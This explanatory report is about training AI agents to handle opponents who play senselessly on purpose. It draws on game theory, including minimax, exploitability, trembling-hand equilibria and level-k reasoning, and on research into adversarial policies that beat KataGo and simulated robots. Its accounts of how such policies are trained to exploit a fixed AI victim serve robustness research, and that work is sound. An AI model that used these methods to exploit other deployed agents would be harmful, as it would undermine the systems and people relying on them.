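# Training AI to anticipate adversaries who behave irrationally or absurdly on purpose

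## What it means to play senselessly on purpose

Some programs that play a game far better than any person lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat. The best-known case is in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, but loses to a novice on the research team. A public Go server ranked the adversary at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

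The puzzle extends beyond Go, because any agent that competes with others, whether it plays a board game, negotiates a price or chooses which gate to watch, needs some expectation of what the other side will do. Designers have mostly prepared their agents for sensible opponents, since those seem the most dangerous. An adversary can sometimes exploit that preparation with moves no competent player would make. In this report, a senseless move is one that would leave the player worse off against a competent opponent. It may still work against a particular agent, as the Go adversary's moves do.

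### Games, strategies and predictions

Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the field as the study of situations where each agent's best action depends on what it expects the others to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, a set of pure strategies for each, and payoff functions. A pure strategy specifies what a player will do at every point where the player has to choose. A payoff is the value of an outcome to a player, expressed as a number. Players may also use a mixed strategy, choosing a pure strategy at random with probabilities fixed beforehand.

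In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one player wins exactly what the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum if a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0.

A best response is the strategy that earns most against a given strategy of the other player. Against someone who always plays rock, it is paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, each a best response to the others. Another encyclopedia article, also titled *Game Theory*, gives the condition in symbols. Write σᵢ* for player i's equilibrium strategy, σ₋ᵢ* for everyone else's, and uᵢ for player i's payoff; then

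uᵢ(σᵢ*, σ₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ*) for every mixed strategy σᵢ that player i could use instead.

Two rock-paper-scissors players who each choose every shape a third of the time satisfy the inequality for a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by changing alone. The article warns that the inequality compares a player's options against only one fixed strategy of the others. A best reply to that strategy may do badly against a different one; for example, paper beats rock but loses to scissors.

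*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines an agent's opponent model as a function that takes in part of the observed history of play and predicts something about the other agent, such as its next action, its goals or the type of player it is. An early example is fictitious play, in which each player treats the frequencies of the other's past moves as the other's strategy. All such methods rest on assumptions. Albrecht and Stone point out that a model that assumes deterministic choices leaves out opponents who randomise deliberately or make mistakes. By the same reasoning, a model that assumes fixed behaviour leaves out an opponent who plays one way for a while to shape the prediction and then switches.

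Self-play, finally, means training an agent on games against copies of itself.

### The three-door game

A small game illustrates these terms. An attacker picks one of three doors, and a defender guards one. Neither sees the other's choice before choosing. Door A is worth 3, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0.5. The attacker gets the value of the chosen door if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gets, so the game is zero-sum. The table shows the attacker's payoff.

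| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B | Defender guards C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker picks A** | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Attacker picks B** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Attacker picks C** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The attacker and defender may meet once or for many rounds. Over many rounds, the defender can build an opponent model from the attacker's past behavior, and the attacker can take this into account.

### Four kinds of odd opponent

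Suppose the attacker opens door C, the one worth least. The defender can learn very little from this odd-looking choice alone, because quite different attackers could have made it.

A weak player makes senseless moves by mistake, because it has misread the values or reasoned badly. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show how such a mistake affects the other player. In the zero-sum game, an agent that plans for the worst expects a payoff of 3, but its human opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the other game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent expects its partner to find the option worth 8, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1. An honest mistake by the other player should therefore help the agent when they are competing and hurt it when they are cooperating.

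A random player picks doors by rolling a die, without regard to what lies behind them. This differs from a mixed strategy in game theory, where the player also leaves the choice to chance but has picked the probabilities for their effect. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) describes another purposeful use of chance, in which learning programs often take random actions to discover which ones work well.

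A player who feigns irrationality acts as if unable or unwilling to pursue their own interest, to gain from the other side's reaction. In the three-door game, this attacker might open C round after round until the defender shifts towards guarding it, and then open A. In the standard example, from diplomacy, a leader who would plainly suffer from nuclear war makes a threat to escalate towards it more believable by seeming not to care about the consequences. The National Security Archive (2023), a research institute in Washington, describes the "madman diplomacy" with which President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger tried to end the Vietnam War. On its account, the policy culminated in a secret worldwide nuclear alert from 13 to 30 October 1969, intended to jar the Soviet leadership into pressing North Vietnam for concessions.

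Another kind of attacker practices against a copy of the defender, playing thousands of rounds and keeping whichever sequence of doors earned the most, however strange it looks. The result is an adversarial policy, a strategy trained only to beat one fixed agent through ordinary moves in the game. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes several that were trained against simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up.

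In most of the games that Gleave and colleagues tested, strange behavior was effective only when a search had fitted it to the victim. To check whether a blocker writhing on the ground wins simply because the situation is out-of-distribution (unlike those in the runner's training), they tried two cruder opponents, one that moved at random and one that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of the time in the running game and in simulated sumo. The result was less clear in a penalty shoot-out, where a kicker can miss unaided and the crude opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time.

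Only feigned irrationality and the adversarial policy are odd on purpose. The weak player would stop making the error if someone pointed it out, and the random player has no aim that the oddness serves. Nixon's feigned irrationality depended on an audience that would revise its beliefs about him, while the Go adversary works without any such change because it exploits a fault that was in KataGo before the game began. Any purpose behind the adversary's play belongs to the people who set up the search.

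"Irrational" is a poor word for either of them if the moves win. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi take a perfectly rational agent to be one that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, given what it knows. An adversarial policy comes close to that description, and the way Gleave and colleagues set up the training makes the point exactly. They hold the victim's strategy fixed, so its replies become part of the environment, like gravity or friction, and the two-player game collapses into a decision problem for one. Training then searches for the strategy that maximises

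Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ the adversary's action, R its reward and γ a factor that discounts later rewards. No term in the sum stands for looking sensible. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi reserve a separate name, perceived irrationality, for cases where an observer misjudges an agent because the observer does not know its goals. They contrast it with behaviour that would be a poor choice whatever the goal. A feigned madman and a trained adversary both belong under perceived irrationality, at least when their calculations are right.

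### Three ways to assume competence

Designers sometimes explicitly build an agent to assume a competent opponent. In 2006 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defined game theory as the study of interactions "among rational players". Programs for chess and similar games long used the minimax principle, which Albrecht and Stone describe as optimising against a worst-case, foolproof opponent. The program finds the most damaging reply to each of its possible moves and picks the move whose worst reply does the least damage, looking as many moves ahead as time allows.

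In a zero-sum game, wrongly assuming that an opponent will play well seems safe if the agent can judge positions accurately, since a foolish reply can only leave it better off than it planned. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this explains why programs that never met a human in training beat human experts. The Go adversary shows that the assumption can fail when the agent's judgment is unreliable. The agent knows every payoff in the two tiny games, but KataGo has to estimate who is winning, so an opponent's bad move helps it only if its estimates are still sound in the position that follows.

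KataGo learns its estimates by playing only against itself, which is another way of implicitly assuming a competent opponent. Its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. During a training game, KataGo searches ahead from each position, using the network to choose moves for both sides. Training then adjusts the network to match the result of the search and to predict who won. Modelling the opponent with one's own network makes sense in these games, as Wang and colleagues note, because the opponent is a copy, but it no longer makes sense when KataGo plays anyone else.

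In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect that self-play is the root cause of the vulnerability. A program that only plays an opponent identical to it in strength and reasoning may have little reason to explore, and may learn to judge positions in a way that fails badly on rare ones. They reached this view partly by elimination. When they trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, it lost to the same class of attack, so the network type is an unlikely cause. They did not train a comparable program without self-play, so self-play is the leading explanation but remains unconfirmed.

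An agent can also pick up the assumption from examples of sensible behaviour. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' predictions of how people choose between gambles with human answers to 9,831 problems, such as choosing between a certain $5 and an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o, then a leading model, reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave less rational answers, which were closer to people's real choices.

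Liu and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the training text, because editing removes mistakes from books and articles and so makes human thought look more orderly than it is. They did not test this. They did find that people share the bias when they interpret someone else's choices, which would make it hard to notice in a model's output. All of this concerns ordinary errors over gambles, with no opponent trying to win, so it is only indirect evidence about how a language model would handle an adversary.

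Anyone who reads a program's design can see the assumptions stated in it, but assumptions learned through self-play or from examples don't appear in any line of code, so someone has to find them by testing.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof, unlike an experiment, can cover every possible opponent, including absurd ones. But it applies only to a strategy that someone has computed exactly, in a game with known payoffs. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, yet KataGo still loses to a beginner. Laboratory experiments with people show how human players reason and how far they depart from the theory, which proofs leave out. These experiments are most informative about deliberate absurdity when participants face a live opponent whom they could profit by fooling.

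An adversary that beats a game-playing program proves that the program has a fault. It also puts a lower bound on the program's exploitability, the amount by which a best-responding adversary can beat the value of the game (the result when both sides play perfectly). A failed attack proves much less, because a better search might have succeeded, and Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to check. Trials of training methods have the same limitation. Tseng and colleagues tested defences that held up well against the attack already known, but newly trained adversaries beat every defended program. Performance against opponents that the agent did not meet in training is therefore the result that matters in such a trial.

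Poker and patrol games allow more precise measurement because, when the game is small enough, researchers can calculate both how much an agent gains by trusting its opponent model and how much it could lose if the model is wrong. Language-model agents are harder to measure because results vary with the model and even with the prompt. The correlation of 0.94 that Liu and colleagues measured fell to 0.28 when GPT-4o answered the gamble questions without reasoning first.

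Field reports involve real stakes and real adversaries, but the motive is often in doubt, and motive distinguishes a feint from a blunder. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not definitively explain the alert. It is the most famous example of feigned madness, but one rival explanation is that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China, in which case it would have been an ordinary warning.

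## Theory: what equilibrium play guarantees against a senseless opponent

A defender at the three doors may not know why an attacker keeps opening C, just as the motive behind the 1969 alert is still unclear. In a two-player zero-sum game with known payoffs, the defender doesn't need to know, because one fixed mixed strategy limits its average loss against every possible attacker, whether competent, confused or pretending to be confused.

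### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the result behind this guarantee. Let x be the attacker's mixed strategy, written as a list of probabilities, y the defender's, and M the table of payoffs to the attacker. The attacker's average payoff is then xᵀMy. Apart from the choice of letters, MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem* gives the theorem as

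max_x min_y xᵀMy = min_y max_x xᵀMy = v.

On the left, the attacker reveals its probabilities first and the defender picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the defender reveals first. With pure strategies, going first is a handicap. A defender who must announce a single door does best with A, but loses 1 when the attacker takes B, while an attacker who must announce a single door gets 0. Once both sides may randomise, both orders give the same number v between 0 and 1, the value of the game.

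To find v for the three doors, suppose the defender guards A with probability p, B with probability q and C with probability r. The three attacks then earn, on average,

- door A: 3(1 − p)
- door B: 1 − q
- door C: 0.5(1 − r).

The defender wants the largest of these to be as small as possible. An attack on door C never earns more than 0.5, so the defender can try leaving it unguarded. Then q = 1 − p, and an attack on B earns p. Guarding A more often lowers the return from attacking A and raises the return from attacking B, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal: 3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4. Attacks on A and B then both earn 0.75. An attack on C earns only 0.5, so C doesn't need a guard.

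No other defence does better, because the attacker also has a strategy that guarantees it an average of at least 0.75. It opens A a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time. If the defender guards A, the attacker averages 3/4 × 1 = 0.75; if the defender guards B, it averages 1/4 × 3 = 0.75; and if the defender guards C, it averages 1.5. So v is 0.75, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A competent attacker therefore opens the less valuable door B most of the time, though this might look odd to an onlooker.

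Here is what various attackers average per round against the defender's equilibrium strategy.

| Attacker | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Plays the equilibrium mix | 0.75 |
| Always opens A | 0.75 |
| Rolls a die to pick a door | 0.67 |
| Opens C five times, then A, and repeats | 0.54 |
| Always opens C | 0.50 |

No other attack pattern added to the table could average more than 0.75, because a sequence of doors can't average more than its best door. This holds even if the defender publishes its probabilities, as long as it makes a new random choice each round and hides the result. The limit applies only to the average, so a single attack can still take more than 0.75, as an attack on A does when it succeeds one time in four and takes 3.

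Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, a doctoral thesis on game-playing programs, proves the minimax theorem for any payoff table. The defender chooses a strategy that minimises v, the highest average payoff any attack can achieve. The attacker chooses a strategy that maximises its own guaranteed average payoff. These problems are linear programs (optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints), and each is the other's dual, so their optimal values are equal. Schmid also shows that in two-player zero-sum games the Nash strategies are the same as the minimax strategies (those with the best worst case). An agent that plays such a strategy and takes each role equally often cannot lose on average to any opponent.

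### Games where someone else's folly hurts

The guarantee depends on the fact that in a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side loses, the other gains. Schmid uses the game of Chicken to show what happens when this isn't true. Two drivers meet at a crossroads, and each can stop or go. Say a driver who stops gets 0, a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, and if both go, they crash and lose 100 each.

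Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other stops; in the third, each stops with probability 100/101. A driver following the equilibrium in which it goes expects a sensible opponent to stop. If the opponent senselessly goes as well, both lose 100. Two sensible drivers can also crash, because each may follow the equilibrium that favours it.

The minimax strategy, which many authors call maximin outside zero-sum games, is to stop. This guarantees a driver 0 against any opponent. The third equilibrium also pays each driver 0 on average, but it loses about 1 per meeting against someone who always goes, so it adds risk without extra reward. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, recall that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Robert Aumann leaned towards minimax play when no equilibrium pays more than minimax.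 Hargreaves Heap and Seven also prove that in some games both players do strictly better by playing minimax than in any Nash equilibrium. Small changes to the payoffs don't alter this ranking, so such games aren't isolated cases, but they require at least three actions for one player and two for the other.

Always stopping is a poor way to drive if nearly everyone else is sensible. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a middle course, in which the agent assumes that an opponent is rational with some stated probability and may do anything otherwise. Suppose the other driver would stop if sensible, but goes regardless with probability s. Going then earns (1 − s) − 100s in the worst case, which is positive only if s is below 1/101, so even a 1% chance of a reckless opponent makes going a small loss on average. Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists, but finding one is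 PPAD-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast as games grow. The designer also has to supply the probability of irrationality, and an adversary has an incentive to make that number wrong.

A third player can break the guarantee even when the payoffs add up to zero. Schmid notes that any game becomes zero-sum if a bystander absorbs the difference. At the crossroads, the bystander could be a garage that earns 200 from each crash and pays 1 to a driver who gets through while the other stops. The garage makes no decisions, and a reckless driver still makes the other one lose 100. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) states that following a Nash strategy provides no performance guarantee in games like these. An agent can still guarantee itself a minimum payoff by treating all the other players as one enemy, but that minimum may be very low.

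### Strategies that are only nearly right

Back at the doors, suppose the defender has the right idea but the wrong numbers. The standard measure of its error is exploitability. In the notation above, the exploitability of the defender's strategy y is

e(y) = max_x xᵀMy − v.

A defender that guards door A 70% of the time and door B 30% lets an attacker earn 0.9 at A, so its exploitability is 0.15. A defender that guards both doors equally often lets an attacker earn 2 at A, so its exploitability is 1.25. Schmid's definition uses the same idea but averages the corresponding shortfall over both players' strategies.

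These errors are easy to find because a competent attacker would profit from them, but others are harder. Suppose a defender plays the 3/4 and 1/4 mix perfectly, except that after five attacks on C in a row it always guards C in the next round. The equilibrium attacker never attacks C, so no number of games against it will reveal the fault. An adversary that attacks C five times and then A collects 5 × 0.5 + 3 = 5.5 over six rounds, or about 0.92 per round. Each attack on C earns 0.25 less than equilibrium play, but the final attack on A earns 2.25 more. The best response to this defender therefore includes moves that would be senseless against a competent one.

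Exploitability measures only a player's worst case, so it can be the same for players of very different skill. Schmid points out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Computing exploitability exactly requires finding a best response by searching the entire game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves. This is infeasible for a game like Go, so researchers train an adversary to get a lower bound instead.

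### Positions that only a blunder can reach

Even an exact equilibrium strategy may include senseless moves in situations that no competent opponent would reach. If the three-door game is played twice and the defender sees the attacker's first choice before the second round, the value is 1.5. Suppose the defender plans to guard A for certain in round two if the attacker opens C in round one. An attacker who opens C gets 0.5, then 1 from the unguarded door B, for a total of 1.5. This is no better than equilibrium play, so the attacker has no reason to deviate, and the defender's plan is consistent with a Nash equilibrium.

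It is still a poor plan, because the defender gives back the 0.25 that the attacker lost by opening C. A defender that kept playing 3/4 and 1/4 would have held the attacker to 1.25 overall. The guarantee holds in both cases, but a Nash strategy is not guaranteed to keep what it gains from a senseless opponent's mistakes. In *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, Farina and Sandholm treat this as a practical defect, since real opponents make mistakes.

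One repair is to require equilibrium play in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that would be a complete game by itself. The second round after an attack on C is a subgame, so this rule excludes the sloppy plan. Selten introduced the rule but later found it too weak. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he renamed it "subgame perfectness" and proposed a stronger requirement in its place.

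The weaker rule falls short when information is hidden. The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) use a game called Guess-the-Ace, invented by Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen. A dealer shuffles 52 cards. Player 1 can end the game immediately, and no money changes hands. Otherwise player 2 guesses whether the top card is the ace of spades, and player 1 pays $1,000 if the guess is right. Player 1 should end the game. Because player 2 then never gets to guess, a Nash equilibrium allows player 2 to plan on guessing "ace of spades", which is right once in 52 times. If player 1 mistakenly lets the game go on, player 2 wins about $19 on average instead of the $981 from guessing that it is some other card. Subgame perfection doesn't help, because player 2 can't see the top card and must make the same guess in all 52 possible situations, so the guess does not start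 a subgame.

Selten's answer was to assume that players sometimes choose actions by mistake. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) describes the construction. Every player must choose every available action with at least some small probability, so that play sometimes reaches every part of the game. A strategy pair is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if Nash equilibria of this altered game approach it as the minimum probabilities shrink towards zero. In Guess-the-Ace, player 1 now fails to end the game with some probability ε. Guessing "not the ace" earns player 2 about 981ε and guessing "ace" about 19ε. The first is larger for every ε above zero, so only "not the ace" remains in the limit.

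Selten proved that every finite game in which players remember what they have seen and done has at least one such equilibrium. Every such equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so in a two-player zero-sum game the agent plays better after blunders without weakening its guarantee.

The trembling-hand model assumes that the agent makes mistakes too. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives an example, adapted from earlier work, in which a player can stop and receive 1 or continue to a second choice between 1 and 0. Continuing is just as good for a player who will choose correctly, but a player who allows for mistakes at the second choice stops at once. This caution makes little sense for a machine that executes its plans reliably, so Farina and Sandholm developed a version in which only the opponent makes mistakes.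 Ganzfried's paper lists nine such refinements that a computer can find in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. That is still impractical for Go, because its tree is too big to write down.

A tremble is also a slip without a purpose. In the two-round door game, the refined strategy responds to an attack on C by going back to 3/4 and 1/4, as if the attacker had slipped and would now play properly. This is exactly right if the attack was bait, but if the attacker likes door C and will open it again, the defender misses a chance to exploit that.

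### Why self-play should find an equilibrium

Most agents learn their strategies through self-play rather than by solving equations, and the theory of self-play is encouraging up to a point. In the crudest scheme, each side switches to a best response to the other's latest strategy. In the three-door game, this produces an endless cycle. The defender guards A, so the attacker opens B; the defender moves to B, so the attacker opens A; the defender returns to A. Averaging the defender's strategies over the cycle doesn't solve the problem. The averaged strategy guards A and B half the time each, so an attack on A has an expected payoff of 1.5, twice the value of the game.

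Fictitious play fixes this by having each side respond to the other's average behaviour so far. In two-player zero-sum games the averages converge to an equilibrium, as Schmid recounts, though this can take exponentially many rounds. A more general argument uses regret, the gap between what a player earned and what its best single action would have earned over the same rounds. Let g be the attacker's average payoff over a long match, and r₁ and r₂ the attacker's and defender's regrets per round.

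1. No single door would have earned the attacker more than g + r₁, so the defender's average strategy concedes at most g + r₁ to anyone.
2. No single guard would have held the attacker below g − r₂, so the attacker's average strategy secures at least that much. The value v is therefore no lower than g − r₂.
3. Subtracting, the exploitability of the defender's average strategy is at most r₁ + r₂.

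Any learning rule that drives regret to zero therefore leads to equilibrium. In regret matching, a simple example, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to how much better it would have done than the actual play, ignoring actions that would have done worse. By Schmid's bound, exploitability in the three-door game is at most about 0.01 after a million rounds.

KataGo went through vastly more self-play than that, and Wang and colleagues still beat it. The proofs assume exact payoffs for every action, but in large games a neural network can only estimate them. Their guarantee also applies to the average of all past strategies, while a program usually competes with its latest network. Go does have the advantage that neither player has hidden information, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games of this kind. But Schmid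 adds that if each side keeps best-responding to the other's latest strategy, the strategies can cycle forever even in such a game, unless every new response is optimal in all positions, including those that the current opponent would never allow.

The three doors show how easily training can miss such positions. Whatever the defender does, either A or B earns the attacker at least 0.75, and C never earns more than 0.5, so an attacker that always best-responds never opens C. This does no harm when both sides have the payoff table. But a neural network that has to learn what each attack is worth would see no examples of C, and its reply to C could be anything. Tseng and colleagues suspect that something similar causes the faults of Go programs. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) applies Selten's idea during learning by keeping a small probability on every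 action at every decision. This reaches every position in a small game, but in Go a long sequence of individually unlikely moves remains extremely rare.

### When beating the last version is not progress

Self-play also assumes that the game is transitive, meaning that strategies can be ranked by strength, so anything that beats the current champion also beats the players the champion beat. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a non-transitive game as one where one strategy can beat a second and the second can beat a third, but the first fails to beat the third. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example. The three-door game is another, if three players each take a turn as attacker and as defender.

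| Player | Attacks | Guards | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A | A | Green, by 3 to 1 |
| Blue | B | A | Red, by 1 to 0 |
| Green | B | B | Blue, by 1 to 0 |

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) identifies a hidden assumption in self-play, that a program that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails when strategies form a cycle, such as when Blue beats Red, Green beats Blue, and Red beats Green. A program that starts as Red can switch to Blue, then to Green, then back to Red, beating its predecessor each time but ending with the strategy it started with.

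Most real games mix the two. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) describes a transitive part, roughly skill, and a cyclic part, and a learning method has to improve in the first without going in circles in the second. Wang and colleagues cite an argument that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, so cycles should occur mainly among weaker players. Their result goes against this, since KataGo beats strong professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary.

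Double oracle methods, which Schmid describes, can in principle prevent cycles. They keep every strategy found so far, solve the game among those strategies, and add each side's best response to the solution. When no best response is new, the solution is an equilibrium of the full game. In the three doors example, the method stops after finding A and B for both players. This guarantee requires an exact search for best responses. If the search misses a strange but effective strategy, the method stops too early and its result still looks complete.

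### Is equilibrium play too cautious?

Even an agent that plays the exact equilibrium does not try to exploit its opponent's mistakes. Against an attacker who always opens C, the equilibrium defender keeps losing 0.5 per round, when it could guard C and lose nothing. An attacker who always opens B is just as predictable but still earns the full 0.75, because B is part of the equilibrium mix and earns as much as the whole mix against this defender. Schmid acknowledges that an optimal strategy may fail to profit from any of a highly exploitable opponent's errors.

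This is a real loss for a program meant to win as much as possible from weak players. But punishing a mistake means leaving the equilibrium, which is risky in the three-door game, where a defender that guards C with certainty has an exploitability of 2.25. Suppose the defender believes that the attacker will open C again with probability c, and that otherwise the earlier visits were a feint and the attacker will open A. Guarding C loses 3(1 − c) on average, while the equilibrium strategy loses 0.5c + 0.75(1 − c). Guarding C is better only if c is above 9/11, or about 82%.

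A long run of attacks on C would justify that much confidence against a weak player, but it is much less reliable evidence against someone feigning weakness, because a feint would begin the same way. The defender can limit the danger by risking only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. The safe methods that researchers have tested in poker and patrol games are based on this approach.

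## Theory: guessing how an opponent reasons, and pretending to reason badly

A defender who leaves the equilibrium strategy to punish an attacker's mistakes has to predict the next attack. The defender can use past rounds to do this, but if there have been few of them, or if the attacker may be putting on an act, the defender also needs some idea of how the attacker decides. Economists have built several models of this, mostly because people in experiments often depart from equilibrium play. An attacker who knows which model the defender is using can exploit the defender's expectations.

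### Levels of reasoning

In the 1990s Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, and separately Rosemarie Nagel, proposed that players differ in how many steps ahead they think. In their level-k model, a level-0 player chooses without any strategy, usually at random. A level-1 player assumes that the other player is at level 0 and makes the best response, a level-2 player does the same for level 1, and so on. No player considers that the other might think as many steps ahead as they do.

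At the three doors, the chain of reasoning runs as follows.

1. A level-0 attacker opens each door a third of the time.
2. A level-1 defender expects random attacks and guards A. This loses 0.5 on average, against 1.17 for guarding B and 1.33 for guarding C.
3. A level-2 attacker expects a guard at A and takes B, for a payoff of 1.
4. A level-3 defender expects an attack on B and guards B.

A level-4 attacker would then take A, a level-5 defender would guard it, and the cycle would start again. Crude self-play produces the same cycle, but here a random attacker starts it.

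The level-3 defender reasons through more steps than the level-1 defender but is in a worse position. Its choice is right against an attacker who reasons exactly two steps, but it loses 3 to one who just goes for the most valuable door. The level-1 defender never loses more than 1. The table gives the defender's average loss.

| Defender | Random attacks | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards A (level 1) | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
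| Plays the equilibrium mix | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Guards B (level 3) | 1.17 | 3 | 0 |

So overrating an opponent can lead to a bigger loss than underrating one. A defender who expects random attacks considers all three doors and protects the most valuable one, while a defender who expects one particular clever move guards against that move even if it leaves a more valuable door open. The difference in losses depends on the payoffs. If A were worth 1.1 instead of 3, the level-1 defender would still risk losing 1, and the level-3 defender would risk losing only 1.1.

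No attacker above level 0 ever opens door C, so a defender who believes the model must attribute any attack on C to a random player. An attacker feigning incompetence would want the defender to think this, but the trick fails. A random player is as likely to open A next as C, so the defender keeps guarding A. The trick works against a defender who instead extrapolates from the attacker's past moves and expects C next.

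### Allowing for several kinds of opponent

The level-3 defender goes wrong by being certain of the attacker's level. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong let each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels. They assume that the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average level. A level-k player ignores the possibility of anyone at its own level or above, and believes that the share of level h among the others is

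f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)).

An average level of about 1.5 fits many experiments with people. Then 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3. A level-3 defender rescales the first three shares and expects a random attacker with probability 0.28, a level-1 attacker with probability 0.41 and a level-2 attacker with probability 0.31. The level-1 attacker thinks the guard is random and opens A, and the level-2 attacker opens B. Guarding A therefore loses 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 1 = 0.45 on average, and guarding B loses 0.28 × 1.17 + 0.41 × 3 = 1.56. The defender avoids the larger loss by guarding A, because it allows for simpler opponents as well as level-2 attackers. Every other defender above level 0 in this version also guards A.

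Adversarial risk analysis extends this idea and lets the analyst choose the opponent types. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) separates three kinds of uncertainty, using the example of Daphne and Apollo bidding for a rare book in a sealed-bid auction. Daphne may be unsure of the book's condition. She does not know what it is worth to Apollo or how much money he has. She also does not know how he chooses his bid. He may work out an equilibrium, bid some fraction of the book's value to him, or try to outguess her. This third kind, which the paper calls concept uncertainty, matters most when an opponent plays strangely.

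The method takes one player's side. For a defender, it goes roughly like this:

1. List the ways in which the attacker might decide, and give each a probability.
2. For each way of deciding, draw the attacker's goals and beliefs at random from the range that seems possible, and work out what such an attacker would do.
3. Repeat many times. The share of draws that end in each attack is the defender's forecast.
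4. Choose the defence with the lowest expected loss under the forecast.

Suppose the defender at the three doors gives probability 0.3 to a random attacker, 0.2 to one who grabs A and 0.5 to a level-2 attacker who takes B. The probability of an attack is then 0.3 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.1 for C. Guarding A loses 0.65 on average, the equilibrium mix loses 0.73 and guarding B loses 0.95. The defender should guard A even though an attack on B is twice as likely.

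Banks and colleagues object to ordinary game theory partly because it is costly to prepare for the most damaging thing an opponent could do, and many opponents are neither so ruthless nor so calculating. In this example, minimising expected loss instead lowers the defender's expected loss by 0.08 per round, but it gives up the protection of randomness. It picks out a single best action (except in a tie), so an attacker who can reproduce the analysis takes B every time and earns 1 instead of 0.75. That risk is tolerable with a stranger met once, but serious with an adversary who can practise against a copy of the defender.

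The list of types matters even more than the probabilities. If the attacker opens C five times in a row, the defender becomes certain that the attacker is random, because the random type is the only one on the defender's list that ever opens C. A random attacker would do this only once in 243 tries, but the list doesn't include an attacker who opens C as bait, and no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. If the defender had initially given a 1% probability to an attacker who opens C five times and then A, the same five attacks would have raised that probability to about 89%.

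If the defender also reserves 1% for an eccentric attacker who really prefers C, the five attacks fit both the eccentric and the impostor perfectly, so the two remain equally likely until the sixth attack. The evidence quickly rules out the random player, but it doesn't change the defender's initial odds between the eccentric and the impostor.

### Why it can pay to seem irrational

So far the attacker's apparent folly has been bait to draw the guard to the wrong door. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an economist who applied game theory to the Cold War, described a different use for apparent folly, in making threats. A threat is a promise to punish the other side if it disobeys, usually in a way that hurts both sides. Once the other side has disobeyed, the punishment comes too late to prevent that and still harms whoever carries it out. A sensible target therefore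 ignores a threat from someone it knows to be sensible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls such a threat empty, because the player who made it would never wish to carry it out.

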